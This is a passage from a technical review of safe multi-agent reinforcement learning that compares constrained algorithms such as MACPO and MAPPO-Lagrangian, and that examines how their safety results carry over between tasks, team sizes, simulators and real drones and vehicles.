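| Humanoid | 0.2 | 32.5 with two | 19.0 | 21.0 with two |
| Swimmer | 20.5 | 20.8 with two | 27.7 | 59.7 with two |
| Walker | 20.2 | 30.2 with two | 4.9 | 0.3 with two |

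CPO met the limit on all six bodies, but MACPO, its multi-agent successor, exceeded it on four of eight tasks. The excess on the hopper task was small enough that it could be due to chance. On the other three, costs were 21% to 30% over the limit. In the original MACPO paper, the algorithm quickly brought costs within their limits. Yaodong Yang is an author of both papers, so the difference can't be attributed to rivals running the algorithm carelessly.

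The cap on policy changes may be part of the reason. Ji and colleagues list a cap of 0.01 for MACPO, which is higher than either cap in the original paper. A smaller cap might have kept the costs down, but an engineer would have to find the right one for each task. The single-agent and multi-agent runs also used different network sizes and amounts of data per update, so the table suggests, but doesn't prove, that dividing the body among agents made the limit harder to meet.

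MAPPO-Lagrangian had the opposite problem on six of the eight tasks, where its cost was below 1, a small fraction of the limit. But on the swimmer, its cost was more than twice the limit. With two agents in the half-cheetah, it earned a reward of 1,751, compared with 2,470 for MACPO, which broke the limit there.

Its multiplier settings also differ from those in the original paper. Ji and colleagues list a starting value of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.78 for the multiplier, while Gu and colleagues listed a learning rate of 0.001. If both lists are correct, the multiplier in the newer tests moved 780 times as fast for the same excess cost. Two papers can therefore report results for "MAPPO-Lagrangian" that are barely comparable.

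The running tasks are probably also easier than warehouse work. Ji and colleagues also tested single agents on navigation tasks, in which a robot drives to goals, pushes boxes or presses buttons among hazards. PPO-Lag exceeded the cost limit on 15 of these 40 tasks, but on only one of the six running tasks. Ji and colleagues link the unstable navigation results to the tasks' randomness. A warehouse robot faces similar variety, which none of the eight multi-agent tasks includes. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer poorly to complex real applications.

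### Simulated traffic

Driving simulators give each agent its own vehicle. *SMARTS* (2020) introduced an open-source simulator for traffic in which several drivers learn at once. Three international competitions had already used it, automatically evaluating thousands of submitted agents. Organisers can keep the test roads secret, which makes a competition a stronger test than a training curve. But SMARTS is a platform for studying how MARL algorithms drive and doesn't define a fixed safety problem, so researchers who use it for safe learning must decide which events count as unsafe and how many to allow.

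*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mainly concerns single agents, but it includes a test with ten cars in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. The cars trained in a car park and at a junction. A crash or an exit from the road ends a car's episode, so an expected-cost limit acts as a chance constraint, as it does for a drone whose flight ends in a crash. But a count of these events doesn't distinguish a scratch from a crash at full speed. MetaDrive can combine many kinds of road, but the cars trained separately in each scene, so the results don't show how cars trained in the car park would drive at the junction.

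### What recent experiments change

Other recent papers change more between training and testing. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a policy that sets a nearby subgoal every eight steps and a separate controller that enforces the constraints on the way there. Its tests use more agents and obstacles than training did. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) combines a learned policy with a safety filter and tests the result on real drones.

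The table below compares these two papers with five others that test safe methods on teams. All seven date from 2025 or 2026. They cover a range of approaches and describe at least part of their test conditions in detail, but they are not a random sample, so their proportions don't represent the field. A dash means the entry is open, not that the answer is no.

| Paper | Tasks | Agents | Settings across tasks | Change between training and test | Real robots |
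|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | driving to separate goals | 3 in training, up to 96 in test | — | team size | 3 and 6 miniature vehicles |
| Zhang and colleagues, Def-MARL | eight tasks in two simulators | 8 in training, up to 512 in the largest test | mostly shared | team size | up to 7 drones |
| *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* | flying through waypoints | 3 in flight | — | move to hardware | 3 drones |
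| *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | car park and junction | 10 | — | separate training for each scene | none |
| *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* | robots with lidar, drones | more in test than in training | fixed unless noted | team size, number of obstacles | — |
| *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* | three running tasks | 2 or 4 | library settings for older methods | none | none |
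| *SafeDiSTL* | transport, navigation, traffic control | — | separate safety rule for each task | — | none |

Team size is the most common change in the table. It is also one of the easiest to make, because in many simulators the experimenter only has to change a number, and a graph network accepts the extra robots. No entry covers a trained team given a new task or cost limit. The teams of real robots had at most seven members, so the evidence for hundreds of agents comes from simulation.

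Tests with larger teams can still reveal problems that don't appear with small ones. With three robots, Def-MARL worked about equally well whether or not the robots exchanged their targets. With 512 robots, Zhang and colleagues measured a safety rate of 99.5% without the exchange and 99.9% with it, a difference of about two unsafe robots per run. The exchange also lowered the task loss.

As in the DGPPO tests, using the same settings across tasks is weaker evidence that a method transfers than it seems if the tasks have similar scales. The method with subgoals has a setting that limits a subgoal's distance to 0.2 units, which may suit a family of simulated robots of about the same size but fail for trucks. *Co2PO* (2026), another method for constrained teams, checks for hazards eight time steps ahead and uses a cost of 0.1 as its hazard threshold. Eight steps are 0.8 seconds for a robot that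 makes ten decisions a second, but eight hours for a grid controller that makes one an hour. A method's hyperparameters can therefore include knowledge of a field even if nobody wrote a rule about that field.

### Driving, drones and traffic control

To be useful outside the benchmarks, a method also has to work with real sensors, motors and software. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one trained policy for connected vehicles, without further training, in a simulator, in a detailed digital copy of their laboratory, and in the laboratory itself.

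Performance fell because the software that controls the real vehicles is structured differently from the simulator's, and because the policy did worse as the surroundings became more realistic. A difference in software can cause problems on its own. If a simulator carries out each command at once but the real system takes a tenth of a second, a real car moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres before it reacts, even if its brakes and the road match the simulator exactly.

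The policy plans the motion of vehicles, so its inputs and outputs are specific to driving, and the study ran it only on vehicles. The three-stage test is more general, and engineers could use it on warehouse robots to find out whether a policy fails because of the control software or the building.

The drone flights in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* show how closely a policy and its safety filter can depend on each other. Each of three small drones had to pass through its own waypoints. Cameras tracked the drones, a laptop sent each one a command every tenth of a second, and an onboard controller followed the commands. The researchers compared a policy trained with the filter to one trained without it, and kept the filter active for both during flight.

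The drones that had trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds, while those that had trained without it took 25.29 seconds. The second group was slower because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing, and that drone had to come back for a second attempt. The comparison uses one recorded flight per policy, so the exact difference may be partly due to chance. But if an engineer adds an existing filter to a new policy, the filter may still prevent collisions, and the drones may take almost twice as long because the policy never learned to work with it.

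In this system, the drone-specific parts are mostly in the onboard controllers. The layer above models each drone as a point that can accelerate in any horizontal direction. That model also fits some wheeled robots, so parts of the method could plausibly transfer to a warehouse. It doesn't fit a forklift, which can't accelerate sideways, and it doesn't apply to a power grid. The flights don't test whether the method transfers to any of these settings.

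*SafeDiSTL* comes closer to a test in several fields, because it applies one method to three simulated tasks, each with a different constraint on the whole team. In transport, a package must keep clear of obstacles. In navigation, the agents must stay connected by radio. In traffic control, the constraint is on the number of vehicles in the core of the network. The designer writes each constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, and the algorithm works out how much each agent contributes to a violation.

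Most of the field knowledge is in a rule that an engineer can read and replace. The researchers trained new policies for each task, with six random seeds, so the study tests whether the algorithm can be reused across tasks, not whether a trained team can. They measured how often a team reached its goal without breaking the rule.

Voltage control in a power grid would be a harder test, because most of the methods for robots rely on positions and distances. The constraint would be easy to translate, since voltage must stay within bounds at every step, like the torque and altitude limits that Kushwaha and colleagues list for robots and drones. But a robot's neighbours are whatever comes within sensing range, whereas distant parts of a grid can affect each other through a power line. An engineer could keep a graph network and draw its edges along the power lines, but would have to replace the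 inputs, the danger function and any braking model. The studies above provide no evidence about how well the adapted method would work.

### Missing tests and failed tests

This does not show that drone methods fail on power grids, because a method that no one has tried in another field has neither succeeded nor failed there. In some cases, however, researchers tried a transfer and it failed.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trained policies with four warehouse robots and tested them with more robots in the same layouts. The policy trained with PPO kept a high success rate with up to eight robots, but its success rate fell steeply beyond ten, and it failed completely at eighteen. A policy trained with IMPALA, another algorithm, failed at sixteen. The robots had no cost limit, and the hall became more crowded as their number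 grew, so these results don't show what a safety constraint would add.

*MARL-GPT* (2026) describes a single large network that learns from demonstrations of several multi-agent games. The network plays those games well, but its zero-shot transfer to new environments "remains limited". Within one combat game, it could handle a different number of agents if it had trained with similar numbers. After training with two of the game's three factions, it did badly with the third, mainly in battles with healing units, because no demonstration had included them. Adding demonstrations with healing units might help. Like the warehouse study, this one measures skill rather than safety.

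Some studies do report successful transfer. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a single policy flew a drone around race tracks it had never seen, in simulation and in reality, without fine-tuning. It had trained on many tracks in parallel, and the training program had switched between them according to the policy's progress. However, the study involved only one drone and set no cost limit.

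Most published failures of safe MARL also involve just a few algorithms. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, both from 2021, are common baselines, so other groups have tested them on many new problems. Newer methods have mostly been tested by their own developers, who choose the tasks and have little reason to publish failures. An algorithm may therefore have more known failures only because more people have tested it.

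Those comparisons also depend on how the baselines are set up. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* runs the older algorithms with a public software library's default settings and gives them ten million steps of experience, ten times as many as the new method gets. That is a fair test of what a user would get without tuning. By contrast, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its constrained baselines a cost limit of 0. At that limit a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, so a poor result would be weak evidence of how the same algorithm performs when some cost is acceptable.

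Whether a method counts as safe can also depend on when training stops. In the ant task with two agents, the new method in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* had no safety cost after 100,000 steps. Its cost then exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, and was back under it by one million.

A method that is safe on every task tested may fail on many others. If an engineer picks three tasks at random from all those a company might need, and the method is safe on all three, it could still fail on up to 63% of the company's tasks, at 95% confidence. With eight random tasks and no failures, the upper limit is 31%. Researchers don't pick their tasks at random, and they tend to choose ones that suit their method, so the real uncertainty is larger.

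### The case for specialised methods

Poor transfer may be worth accepting. A barrier function for a braking robot contains the robot's stopping distance, which makes it useless on a power grid but is also why an engineer can trust it in the warehouse. For a company with one warehouse, a proof that its robots can always stop in time is very valuable, and it doesn't matter whether the method also works on grids.

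Garg and colleagues' comparison of method families supports this argument, because the methods in it that need less knowledge of the system give weaker guarantees. Shields are the only family whose guarantees they consider valid in practice, but shields need known dynamics, and some also need a domain expert. Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning needs neither, but its guarantees hold only in theory.

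Under this argument, somebody must still supply that knowledge again at every new site and notice when it goes out of date at the old one. A polished floor, worn brakes or a robot from another manufacturer can invalidate a specialised proof even within the same warehouse. Garg and colleagues themselves list transferring theoretical guarantees to practice as an open problem. For some systems, such as patients who respond differently to the same dose, there is no exact model from which to build the shield.

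The defence also covers only specialisation that makes a method safer. A stopping distance qualifies because it supports a proof. A multiplier learning rate that happens to work on one simulated robot does not, so its failure on the next robot is a defect. An engineer could therefore reasonably insist on a shield made for the building and still prefer a learning algorithm that works in many buildings without retuning. The policy would have to train with that shield in place, or the robots may lose as much time as the drones whose filter was first used in flight.
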